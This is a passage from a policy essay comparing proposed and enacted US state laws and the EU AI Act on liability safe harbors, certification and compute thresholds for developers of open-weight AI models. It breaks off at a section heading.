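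In other respects, the bill suits open releases well. The developer only has to show that it followed its protocol before release, while it still controls the model. It has to describe how it will monitor for harm only to the extent that it deploys the model itself. The bill does not expressly require the developer to update the documents after release, even if the developer discovers a new danger or someone else modifies the weights. This makes compliance easier for an open-weight developer, but the public documents could be badly out of date by the time a critical harm occurs.

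### How Illinois chose a different bill

OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444 in April 2026. The company told Wired that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems while letting people and businesses use the technology. It told Fortune that it would keep working with states while there is no federal legislation, and that it hoped their laws would inform a national framework. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* described the endorsement as a change of approach for OpenAI, which had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills.

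Anthropic announced in mid-April that it opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability," according to Munis. His description overstates the bill's scope, since developers would remain liable for smaller harms and for harms they cause recklessly.

Anthropic supported a different bill, SB 3261. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026) page, the bill would have required frontier developers and large chatbot providers to write, publish and follow a public safety and child protection plan. Munis reported that it would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. So the two companies disagreed about whether a law on safety documents should reduce or increase developers' liability.

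Neither bill passed. *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) describes two long hearings in April on nearly four dozen AI bills, followed by private negotiations that included both companies. In May, Senate Democrats introduced a package of eight bills centered on SB 315. SB 315's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, had sponsored the Senate's version of the child protection bill, and said the change reflected "recommendations and red lines" from the negotiations. SB 315 left out the child protection requirements but kept independent audits. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

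In the same week, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI wrote to the Illinois Senate, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," in testimony quoted in Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. She wrote that OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence on the safe harbor for an endorsement.

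This explanation is hard to accept, because SB 3444 does very little without the safe harbor. Developers have to publish the protocol and the report only if they want protection from liability. OpenAI had testified in favor of a bill whose main effect was to limit its own liability. The bill's sponsor had also described it as "an initiative of OpenAI," according to Transformer. OpenAI may still have cared mainly about getting a state to accept federal evaluations, and paid less attention to what the state would give in return.

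SB 3444 never left committee. According to the Illinois General Assembly, the Senate set a March 27 deadline for committee action, extended it three times, and sent the bill back to the Assignments committee on May 22. In July, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026) still listed this as the last action. The bill can formally remain pending until the current General Assembly ends in January 2027.

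The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously on May 27, over the objections of trade groups including the American Innovators Network, which is backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. The trade association NetChoice told House members that the audit requirement was impossible to meet on the bill's timeline (Bos, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). Lawmakers postponed the audit requirement from 2027 to 2028 and added the rule against private suits for violations, Capitol News Illinois reported. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

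### What relief SB 315 gives developers

SB 315 gives developers no protection from negligence or product liability suits. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, preserves all duties under other laws and does not "limit any rights or remedies under existing law." It therefore would not bar the clinics' negligence suit, even if the lab had published every document on time and passed every audit.

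The act does contain one exception that Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* calls a limited "safe harbor." The act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. If a large lab reported after careful testing that its safeguards would stop an amateur from making a biological weapon, and this turned out to be wrong, the attorney general could not fine the lab under this act for the statement. The fine would otherwise be at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, so the exception saves the lab little compared with what a lawsuit over the weapon could cost.

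A developer may also be able to comply with the act by following a federal law or standard. SB 3444 has similar alternative routes, but under this act the state must first find that the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent, including on independent audits. A developer that uses this option avoids duplicate paperwork but gets no immunity.

The act clearly applies to open releases, because it defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to others for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, which fits uploading weights. The developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model. If the developer and its affiliates have combined annual revenue above $500 million, the report must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, and from 2028 the company must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every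 year.

The act requires a developer to publish a new report when it deploys a substantially modified version of its own model, but not when someone else modifies the model and uploads it. That person might have to publish a report instead, because the act counts the computing power used for both the original training and any later fine-tuning. On one reading, a small company that fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model would therefore become a frontier developer. It would not be fined for failing to publish, because the act's penalties for missing documents apply only to large developers.

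The audits would make it harder for a company to publish a protocol and then ignore it. An auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and describe any material deviations. A developer can't choose an auditor in which it has a financial interest or make the auditor's payment depend on the result. If the auditor found that a lab had skipped a test described in its framework, the clinics could use the published report in their lawsuit.

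But the auditor checks whether the company has complied, not whether its model is safe enough to release. An annual audit might not find the skipped test until months after the release. A closed developer could then suspend access while it ran the test, but an open-weight developer would be testing a model whose weights were already public.

### Whether disclosure should earn immunity

Supporters of the two bills want developers to disclose safety information earlier than ordinary liability would make them. A lawsuit might reveal a developer's test results years after an accident, and only if somebody is hurt and can afford to sue. A safe harbor could get similar information published before anyone uses the model. This would be especially valuable for an open-weight model, because hundreds of companies might read the same model card while deciding whether to build on it. The developer would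 gain some certainty about its liability for what other people do with the model. Under the RISE Act, a developer that thought the conditions were too burdensome could forgo the safe harbor and remain subject to existing law.

Critics think the public would be giving up too much. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, told Munis that SB 3444 offered "near total protection" from liability for extreme events in exchange for "a very weak requirement." Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI called the bill a contender for the "worst state AI bill of all time." Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, objected to the recklessness standard. She said that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind, and that proving a developer had caused harm intentionally would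 be very hard.

Lior's comparison may assume more liability than AI developers currently face. It fits activities such as blasting with explosives, for which courts impose strict liability, but whether releasing an AI model belongs in that category is far from settled. Even so, SB 3444 would protect negligent developers, and negligence is the ordinary standard of liability for nearly everyone else.

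The case for the RISE Act seems considerably stronger than the case for SB 3444, because the person who receives the information can act on it. A doctor who reads that a model performs badly on children's doses can avoid using it for children, and can be sued for ignoring the warning. Nobody is in that position under SB 3444. Reading the developer's safety protocol would not have helped a person killed in an attack with a biological weapon. Regulators and researchers could read it and raise the alarm, but the bill gives nobody the power to stop the model's release.

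Disclosing how a model performed also does not show that it is safe, since a developer could publish an excellent model card for a dangerous model. Under SB 3444, the developer's main legal reason not to release such a model would be the exception for recklessness. That exception might reward labs that test less carefully, because the bill does not set a minimum standard for the tests. Suppose one lab tests its model thoroughly and finds that, without safeguards, it gives useful help with a pathogen. If the lab publishes both this result and the weights, it has supplied the best evidence that it consciously disregarded a serious risk. Another lab runs a few superficial tests, finds nothing and publishes a clean report. Its model may be just as dangerous, but victims would have a harder time proving that the lab was reckless.

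Open weights partly solve this problem, because outside researchers can repeat a developer's tests on the model itself and look for dangers the developer missed. Researchers studying a closed model usually depend on the access the company allows. However, the check on an open model comes after release, when the developer can correct a misleading report but cannot recall the model.

SB 315 weakens the case for offering developers immunity in return for disclosure, at least for the largest companies, because Illinois will get most of the documents that SB 3444 called for, plus audits, without giving up anyone's right to sue. Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, which supported SB 315, said it "replaces blind trust with verifiable disclosure," according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*.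 An offer of immunity might still persuade smaller open-weight developers to publish risk assessments that SB 315 does not require of them. It might also persuade large developers to disclose information that the RISE Act calls for and SB 315 does not, such as their training data sources and the instructions they gave to raters.

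## Passing tests or certification before release

Under the disclosure bills, a developer could earn protection for a dangerous model by describing it honestly. In a March 2024 comment to NTIA, the digital-rights group Public Knowledge (Garcia and colleagues) had suggested a more demanding condition for open models, which was testing and certification before release. The law would treat the developer of a certified model as having met its duty of care and would apply the lenient rules for ordinary software. Developers could still release a model without a certificate, but they would be strictly liable for any reasonably foreseeable harm it caused.

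### Strict liability for uncertified models

A developer that ignores the RISE Act's conditions stays under existing law, but one that ignored Public Knowledge's conditions would be worse off than it is today. In the clinics' $40 million lawsuit, the clinics had a 30% chance of winning under ordinary negligence, so the lab's expected liability was $12 million. If the clinics no longer had to prove carelessness, their chance might rise to 60% and the lab's expected liability to $24 million. They would still have to show that the model caused the shutdown and that the harm was foreseeable.

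A certified lab's liability is less clear. If certification conclusively established that the lab had met its duty of care, the negligence claim would fail and the lab would owe nothing. But the rules for ordinary software let a company disclaim liability only to its own users, so the clinics could still sue for negligence. On that reading, the certified lab would face the same $12 million as before, and the scheme would only raise the liability of uncertified labs.

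Garcia and colleagues wanted to encourage open models but acknowledged that it is hard to apply liability to a model that depends on a community for oversight and improvement. They compared certification to the safety rules for cars and drugs. But a drug company needs the government's approval before selling a new drug, while American carmakers certify their own cars. Their comment does not specify who would certify AI models or which tests they would use, but they expected developers to renew their certificates periodically.

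Garcia and colleagues cite a similar proposal in Matthew Scherer's article *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), which would have a government agency certify AI systems. People harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence, while the makers of uncertified systems would be strictly liable. Scherer's proposal avoids the ambiguity in Public Knowledge's version because certified developers would clearly remain liable for negligence.

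Arnold (2023), then at the Legal Priorities Project, reached a position similar to Public Knowledge's in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, but started from the danger that criminals would strip safeguards from weights that nobody could recall, rather than from the benefits of openness. Arnold asked Congress to consider making developers strictly liable for malicious use of their weights, whether the weights were published or stolen. Holding developers liable only for stolen weights would give them a perverse incentive to publish their weights to avoid liability.

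Arnold recognized that strict liability could discourage open releases, and suggested that Congress let developers apply for a safe harbor or limit the rule to the largest developers. The statement doesn't specify what an applicant would have to do. Arnold's rule would cover fewer cases than Public Knowledge's. It would apply to the attack on the clinics but not to the medication app that recommended a fatal dose, because nobody used that model maliciously.

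An open-weight developer may face so little liability today that it has no reason to pay for testing. Both proposals address this by raising liability first, which is politically much harder than offering relief alone.

### How SB 813 would have worked

California's SB 813 offered the relief without the strict liability. State Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, introduced it in February 2025. The organization Fathom was its sponsor, California's term for a group that promotes a bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), describes the original scheme.

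Under the bill, a private organization would apply to the state attorney general to become a certifier, or "multistakeholder regulatory organization." It would submit a plan for auditing developers, dealing with risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and deciding how long a certificate would last and which updates would require a new one. The attorney general would assess the plan, the applicant's staff and its independence from the AI industry, but could not modify the plan. The attorney general would have to designate at least one certifier, and each designation would expire after three years.

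A developer could then ask a certifier to check whether it had exercised "heightened care" and followed best practices, both before and after deployment. If somebody later sued over an injury or property damage, the developer could avoid liability by proving, as an affirmative defense, that the model was certified at the time of the injury. The defense would protect even a reckless developer, but not one whose misconduct was intentional.

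Developers of open-weight models would have had trouble keeping this defense. Suppose the lab published certified weights in 2027 and its certificate lapsed in 2029. If a criminal used an old copy against the clinics in 2030, the lab would have no defense. To stay protected, the lab would have to keep renewing the certificate for as long as anyone might misuse a copy, and the certifier might refuse to renew it once safety standards had improved.

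The committee's staff read the defense as covering deployers and users as well as developers, so one certificate could have protected many parties. They gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not recover damages from either the company or the developer. With a popular open-weight model, hundreds of companies might have claimed the same protection without going through certification themselves.

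### How the legal benefit shrank

Consumer groups and plaintiffs' lawyers opposed the bill. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already consider a certifier's standards, so a company could show in its defense that it had met good ones. The group also argued that poor standards should not deprive an injured person of a claim.

More surprisingly, business groups opposed it too, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet. The Chamber called terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" unclear, and both groups objected that the certifiers would exclude industry's expertise. So they apparently didn't think near-immunity outweighed these drawbacks. They may also have worried that the voluntary standards would become the measure of reasonable care even for companies that never sought a certificate.

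In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. The presumption protected only developers, and a claimant could overcome it with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. This is close to the "bursting bubble" rule, which adds almost nothing to a claimant's burden in a negligence case, so the change removed nearly all of the bill's legal value to developers.

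The bill reached the Senate Appropriations Committee in May 2025 but did not pass it until January 2026. By then McNerney had also dropped the presumption, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). TechNet had opposed the earlier version, which offered a large incentive, and now objected, correctly, that the framework "lacks clear incentives."

The Senate passed the bill 31 to 7. In July 2026, the bill again included a legal benefit, though a different one, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). A new clause made an audit of a model under the bill's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from the model. This is nearly what the Consumer Attorneys had said the law should be.

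Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations," the new name for certifiers. The act doesn't require any developer to hire one. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), a companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors by 2029 and will then bar unregistered people from conducting the audits it covers. OpenAI supported both laws.

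The evidence clause adds very little to the existing rule that compliance is evidence of care. It mainly saves the lab an argument about whether the jury may hear about the audit. Because the clause refers to the fact that an audit took place, whatever the result, the clinics could presumably also use it to show the jury an audit that found serious problems.

### Ohio and Connecticut

Ohio legislators are considering H.B. 628, a bill much closer to the original SB 813. Representative Ty Mathews introduced it in December 2025 (Maisva, 2026, *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*). A House committee held hearings on it in March 2026, and Fathom testified in favor (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 628*).

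The Ohio attorney general would license each certifier to verify particular risks. If a verified model injured someone through one of those risks, the court would presume that the developer and deployer were not liable. To overcome this presumption, the claimant would need clear and convincing evidence of misconduct on a short list, such as recklessness, deceiving the certifier, hiding a newly discovered risk or failing to make a correction the certifier had ordered. The claimant would also have to show that the misconduct caused the injury. Ordinary carelessness is not on the list, so a lab that was careless in a way its certifier never asked about would keep its protection. This makes the presumption much stronger than California's was.

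Limiting the presumption to particular risks would matter a lot for open weights, because strangers can use a general-purpose model for almost anything. If the certifier had verified only that the lab's model would not help with biological weapons, the lab would have no presumption against the clinics, whose losses came from malware.

Corrections would also be difficult. Suppose the certifier discovers that the model writes a dangerous kind of malware and orders the lab to fix it. The lab can upload a corrected version, but criminals can keep using the old one. The clinics could argue that the lab had failed to make the correction, and whether they were right might depend on how the certifier had worded its order. A certifier used to closed models might order the lab to suspend access, which the lab could not do for copies already downloaded.

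Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 originally contained a safe harbor program that would have given participants certain protections under the state's privacy and unfair trade practices laws (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The Senate replaced it with a more cautious pilot program. The state may approve up to five certifiers for the pilot, which runs from July 2027 to June 2030, according to the Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). Governor Ned Lamont signed the bill in May 2026, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026).

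In Connecticut, a developer can use its certificate as evidence only when a private party sues over injury or property damage of a kind the certifier checked for. It can't use the certificate against the attorney general, and it loses the right to use it in a private suit if it acted recklessly, misled the certifier or failed to make a required correction. A judge may therefore have to decide whether the developer was reckless before the jury can see the certificate. Since courts generally admit evidence that a defendant followed safety standards, these limits could leave a certified developer slightly worse off than it would have been without the pilot.

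### Who pays the certifier

California's act lets a certifier accept payment at market rates from the company it is assessing, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This prevents the company from directly buying a pass, but the certifier still has an interest in being hired again.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that competing certifiers would lower their standards to attract clients. Suppose two certifiers charge the same fee, but one fails a third of the models it examines and the other fails one in twenty. Under the original SB 813, both certificates gave the same defense, so a developer would have good reason to choose the lenient certifier. Under the final act, a jury can give less weight to a certificate from a certifier that passes nearly every model. This weaker legal benefit should make the competition less harmful, but it also gives developers less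 reason to seek a certificate.

Having too few certifiers would also be a problem. Fathom told the committee that only a handful of organizations, including itself, were likely to qualify. Three advocacy groups questioned whether anyone except perhaps Fathom could meet the requirements. A single certifier would have no competitor to undercut, but an open-weight lab that it rejected could not seek certification elsewhere.

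Fathom answered that similar arrangements already work, and pointed to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, the cybersecurity frameworks of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the LEED program for green buildings. These comparisons are not very reassuring, because none of the three gives paying clients legal protection, the combination that worried the committee. The first two bodies write standards and don't sell certificates to the companies that use them. LEED does certify buildings, but its certificate doesn't stop an injured visitor from suing the owner.

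Anthropic has suggested paying evaluators from government or pooled funds, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. This would suit open-weight models especially well because anyone can download the weights. A fund could therefore pay for tests of a widely used model even if its developer had no money or had closed down. But someone would have to decide which of the many thousands of open models to test.

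### When a certificate proves wrong

Under the original SB 813, if a certifier approved a model that then injured people, the victims would usually have borne the loss. The attorney general could revoke the certifier's designation after a significant harm, but the committee's staff pointed out that the bill provided no other consequence, however serious the certifier's misconduct.

One alternative is to let victims sue the certifier. NTIA asked whether auditors should owe a duty to the public as well as to their clients. Full liability might leave no certifiers. If a certifier charges $400,000 and faces a 2% chance of paying the clinics' $40 million, its expected loss is $800,000, twice its fee. It would have to charge well over that or refuse the work. The Future Society, a nonprofit that commented to NTIA, objected that making auditors fully liable would wrongly assume that they can detect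 novel risks. It preferred to share liability among developers, deployers and auditors. It also warned of "liability-washing," in which a company commissions an audit mainly to escape responsibility.

Ohio's bill would require the attorney general to revoke a certifier's license if a model it verified caused a material harm of the type the certifier was supposed to prevent, although the certifier might first get a chance to fix the problem. This would give certifiers a strong reason to be strict. However, the presumption depends on verification by a licensed organization, so revocation could also endanger the protection of every other developer that used the same certifier.

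A certifier in that position would be wary of open-weight models, because its whole business would depend on what strangers do with copies that neither it nor the developer controls. It might refuse to verify open models, or charge much more to do so, even though the bill treats open and closed models alike.

### What a small lab could afford

Little public information is available about what certification would cost. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used $400,000 worth of AI tokens in one investigation of a hack at Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. OpenAI paid for the tokens. The figure excludes salaries and comes from an incident investigation, so it is only a rough guide to the price of a certificate.

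Suppose certification costs $400,000 and the lab sees a 2% chance of a lawsuit like the clinics'. Under a negligence rule, a certificate that removed all liability would save the lab an expected 2% of $12 million, or $240,000, so the lab would not buy it. If uncertified labs were strictly liable, as Public Knowledge proposed, the certificate would save an expected 2% of $24 million, or $480,000, and the lab would buy it.

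But these figures apply only to a lab that could pay $40 million. A lab with $5 million in assets could lose at most $5 million, so its expected loss under strict liability would be 60% of that, or $3 million, and a 2% chance of that loss comes to $60,000. The lab would therefore release the model uncertified. A hobbyist would have even less reason to pay for certification. Strict liability would lead well-funded labs to certify their models, but many of the people who fine-tune and republish open models would not.

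Cheaper testing would help. Garcia and colleagues want regulation to scale with a developer's resources and with whether it releases a model commercially, which could lower the price of a test for a university lab. California's act directs the agency to let companies reuse similar audits where practicable. A large developer that already pays for an annual audit in Illinois might therefore avoid paying twice, but a small lab with no audit to reuse wouldn't benefit.

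### Whether good enough tests exist

In a 2025 letter opposing AB 1405, four business groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent." They said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct for auditors and the resources for such complex work. Supporters of SB 813 largely agreed. The Alliance for Secure AI told the Assembly committee in 2026 that there were no reliable standards for who is qualified to test advanced AI.

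The business groups concluded that it was too early to create auditing requirements, while the Alliance saw the gap as a reason to start building the institutions. In 2025, a group of academics and civil society experts made the related argument that independent experts could update safety standards faster than a traditional agency as the technology changed. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the voluntary approach but cautioned lawmakers against prematurely creating expectations about what the rules should be and who should certify companies.

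The argument for starting early seems right for audits but much weaker for liability relief. A state can learn from a poor test while injured people keep their right to sue, but if passing that test defeats their claims, they bear the losses from the state's experiment. Connecticut's pilot follows this reasoning fairly closely, since the state will evaluate it by the end of 2028, before deciding whether to make it permanent.

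Ohio's approach of licensing certifiers for one risk at a time is a partial answer. Applicants would have to define an acceptable level of each risk and propose a way to measure it. This might be feasible for a narrow risk, such as a medical model confusing two drugs, but it is much harder for misuse of a general-purpose model, because the certifier has to anticipate what criminals will try. For open weights, the certifier would also have to test the model without its safeguards, and the results might not hold once someone has retrained it.

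### Whether open models should get their own rules

Public Knowledge wanted the law to favor openness. Its approach would hold developers of closed models to a higher standard because the public can't inspect those models. A developer's responsibilities would also depend on how open it was, so a company that published its weights but kept its training data and code secret might not get the most favorable treatment.

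R Street, a free-market think tank, and the Center for Data Innovation disagreed. ITIF's *Public Interest Group Offers New Liability Regime for Closed AI Foundation Models* reports that they wanted NTIA to be "agnostic" between open and closed models. The Center argued that operating systems and mobile devices show there is demand for both, and that competition between them benefits users. (Google, Microsoft and Meta, which between them had interests in both kinds of model, all supported the Center.)

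The victim's position offers a good argument for neutrality between open and closed models. A patient who receives a fatal dose is no better off because the model was open, and it would be strange if the family's right to compensation depended on how the developer distributed its software. Openness lets outsiders find flaws, but a developer could get credit for that under an ordinary negligence standard by showing that it invited scrutiny and acted on their findings.

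SB 813 and the Ohio bill do not distinguish between open and closed models, but they can favor closed ones because they were designed around a developer that can monitor its model, correct it and withdraw it when the certificate ends. To give open-weight developers a comparable chance of keeping their protection, a legislature would have to base the certificate on what the developer did before release and specify that correcting the official copy is enough. The public would then bear more of the risk from older, uncorrected copies.

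## Staying below a compute or capability threshold

Many AI laws cover only models above some threshold, usually set by the number of operations used in training. A developer whose model stays below the threshold has nothing to test, publish or prove. This makes it the cheapest kind of safe harbor to enter, and a better option than certification for a small lab that can't afford a certificate. But it usually protects developers only from regulatory duties.

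If a statute requires safety protocols only above a threshold of 10^26 operations, a lab that trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10^25 operations doesn't have to write one. A clinic harmed by the model can still sue the lab for negligence.

A legislature could also put a threshold into liability law itself. Arnold's suggestion of limiting strict liability to the largest developers would have had this effect, because smaller developers would have stayed under the negligence rule. (SB 3444 did the reverse and offered immunity only to developers above its threshold.)

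### What a threshold can measure

Compute thresholds are popular partly because a developer can estimate the number of operations, and so know which rules will apply, before spending money on training. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations, and the AI Diffusion Framework, a US rule, used 10^26 (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). The number of operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and an even rougher one to whether it is dangerous.

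A cost threshold, such as $100 million of computing, reassures small developers because they won't exceed it by accident. However, fewer models will reach it as chips get cheaper.

Revenue thresholds show whether a company can afford to comply. The $500 million revenue threshold for audits under Illinois's SB 315 sensibly exempts a university lab, but it could also exempt an independent startup that has raised $2 billion from investors and gives its models away. Such a startup might have millions of downloads but hardly any revenue.

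A threshold based on measured capability is the closest proxy for the danger that legislators care about, but nobody can know which side of the threshold a model is on until someone has built it and tested it thoroughly. Early drafts of California's SB 1047 tried to combine a compute threshold with a judgment about capability.

### The limited duty exemption in SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of very large models to write safety protocols and be able to shut their models down. The early drafts covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and any other model that would probably perform about as well on common benchmarks, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*.

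A developer could avoid most of these duties if its model was harmless. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, as introduced, required every developer of a covered model to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination." To make one, the developer had to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a "hazardous capability," such as helping someone kill large numbers of people with a biological weapon. Amendments in April 2024 renamed the determination the "limited duty exemption" and made the decision optional (California Legislature, *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

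The June 5 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lowered the standard again. A developer had to provide "reasonable assurance," which did not mean full or practical certainty. It could do this by showing that its model would be no more capable overall than another model that was already exempt, or than a smaller model that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities. The developer then had to certify the basis for its decision under penalty of perjury, but no agency had to approve the decision first.

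The exemption accounted for the fact that others can modify open weights. A capability counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out, and the developer had to leave a margin for later modifications. A lab could not qualify just because its model refused dangerous requests at release.

The bill also protected developers who wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith. A developer would still count as having complied if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the bill's other requirements. This protection would have been much more useful for closed models. Suppose a lab finished training on March 1, published the weights on March 10 and discovered a hazardous capability on March 20. It could report the mistake in time and shut down its own copy, but people who had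 downloaded the weights would continue using theirs. If it discovered the problem in July, it would already have missed the deadline. A careful open-weight lab would therefore have finished testing before releasing the weights.

### Why the committee removed the exemption

In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed abolishing the exemption. Its analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), gives two reasons. The first came from the California Chamber of Commerce, which complained of a "perpetual catch-22" in which a developer had to train a model to learn whether it was safe, but had to determine this before training it.

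The Chamber was partly right about testing, but it overstated the problem. The June 5 text let a developer begin training without the exemption if it followed the safety rules, which applied only "until that covered model is the subject of a limited duty exemption." So a developer could apparently train under the full rules, test the finished model and then claim the exemption.

The committee's other reason was that the bill assumed models above a certain size were inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them completely. This is less convincing, because legislators chose the compute threshold as a proxy for danger they could not measure directly, and good evidence about a particular model is better than a proxy. The LessWrong post *thoughts on sb 1047* argued that dropping the exemption made the bill more costly without improving safety. That seems right for harmless models,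 although the committee could reasonably worry about letting developers judge their own models.

The June 5 amendments had already removed the bill's other link to capability, the test of similar performance, so the bill covered only models that both exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thezvi objected that the law would now weaken over time instead of getting stronger. Under the earlier version, a cheap model that matched the performance of a 10^26-operation model from 2024 would have been covered, and its developer could have used the exemption if the model was less capable than others already known to be harmless. Without the exemption, a performance test fixed at the 2024 level would eventually have imposed the full rules on hobbyists.

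### Who answers for a fine-tuned model

SB 1047 also set a threshold for when a fine-tuned model became someone else's responsibility. Under the June 5 text, a fine-tuned model stopped being a "derivative" of the original once the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original training compute. The committee replaced the percentage with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. For a model that took 10^26 operations to train, the two rules give similar thresholds. For a model that took ten times as much compute, the percentage rule would have required 2.5 × 10^26 operations of fine-tuning, so responsibility would have passed to the fine-tuner much sooner under the fixed threshold.

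The final text, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces, added a cost test. A person who fine-tuned a covered model became its developer only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Nearly everyone who fine-tunes open models would have been below both figures and had no obligations under the bill.

The original developer would have remained responsible, and the committee's own staff doubted that the developer could meet that responsibility. According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI also told customers that a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens. On those numbers, a stranger can alter a model with one 65-millionth as much data as its original training used,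 so the stranger who removed the refusals from the lab's model would have been far below the threshold.

Reason's *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation* argued that developers would need "superhuman foresight" to prevent misuse of their models and would keep them closed. The final bill was milder than that. It required only reasonable care and excluded harms that the developer's release had not caused or materially enabled. Developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. But the bill also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a catastrophe. Because anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, this might sometimes have prevented developers from publishing the weights at all.

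The final wording may have contained a gap that favored open developers. It counted a copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this wording excluded a copy that a stranger fine-tuned for $1,000. The drafters can hardly have intended this, since the same text required developers to test for the risks of later modifications.

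The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, according to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous.

Even if the exemption had survived, it would probably have done little for a lab facing a private lawsuit. Under the committee's version, the bill's duties were in addition to those under other laws and did not limit existing rights or remedies. Staying outside the bill would have spared a developer its paperwork and state penalties. Under that version, the attorney general could seek up to 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation, or up to $12 million if that cost was $120 million.

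### The European Union's relief for open models

The AI Act exempts developers of open models from some duties if the models stay below a threshold. Developers of general-purpose AI models normally have to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models. The act waives both duties if the developer publishes the model's weights, along with information about its architecture and use, and releases the model under a free and open-source license that lets people use, modify and redistribute it. A developer based outside the EU that meets these conditions also doesn't have to appoint a representative there.

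The developer still has two duties: to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of the content it used for training. For a lab mainly worried about a copyright suit over its data, the duties the act waives are therefore easier than the ones it keeps.

A developer loses this relief if its model poses "systemic risk," which the act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not the weights are public. Unlike SB 1047's threshold, this one creates only a presumption, so a developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size. This resembles the limited duty exemption, except that the European Commission decides whether the argument succeeds. The Commission can also designate a dangerous model below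 the threshold as posing systemic risk.

The act waives only regulatory duties, so a European clinic could still sue an exempt developer under national negligence law or, in some cases, under the separate rules on product liability. The waiver may even slightly weaken the developer's defense, because it would have fewer records to show that it had been careful.

Atkinson (2025) argues in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* that open developers should meet the same legal standards as everyone else, since there is no reason to think that open AI benefits society more than closed AI. The argument is strongest for duties that protect outsiders, such as copyright holders, and the act keeps those duties. It is weaker for the duty to inform companies that build on the model, because they can examine the weights themselves, though they can't learn the developer's test results from the weights alone.

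### How a fixed threshold drifts

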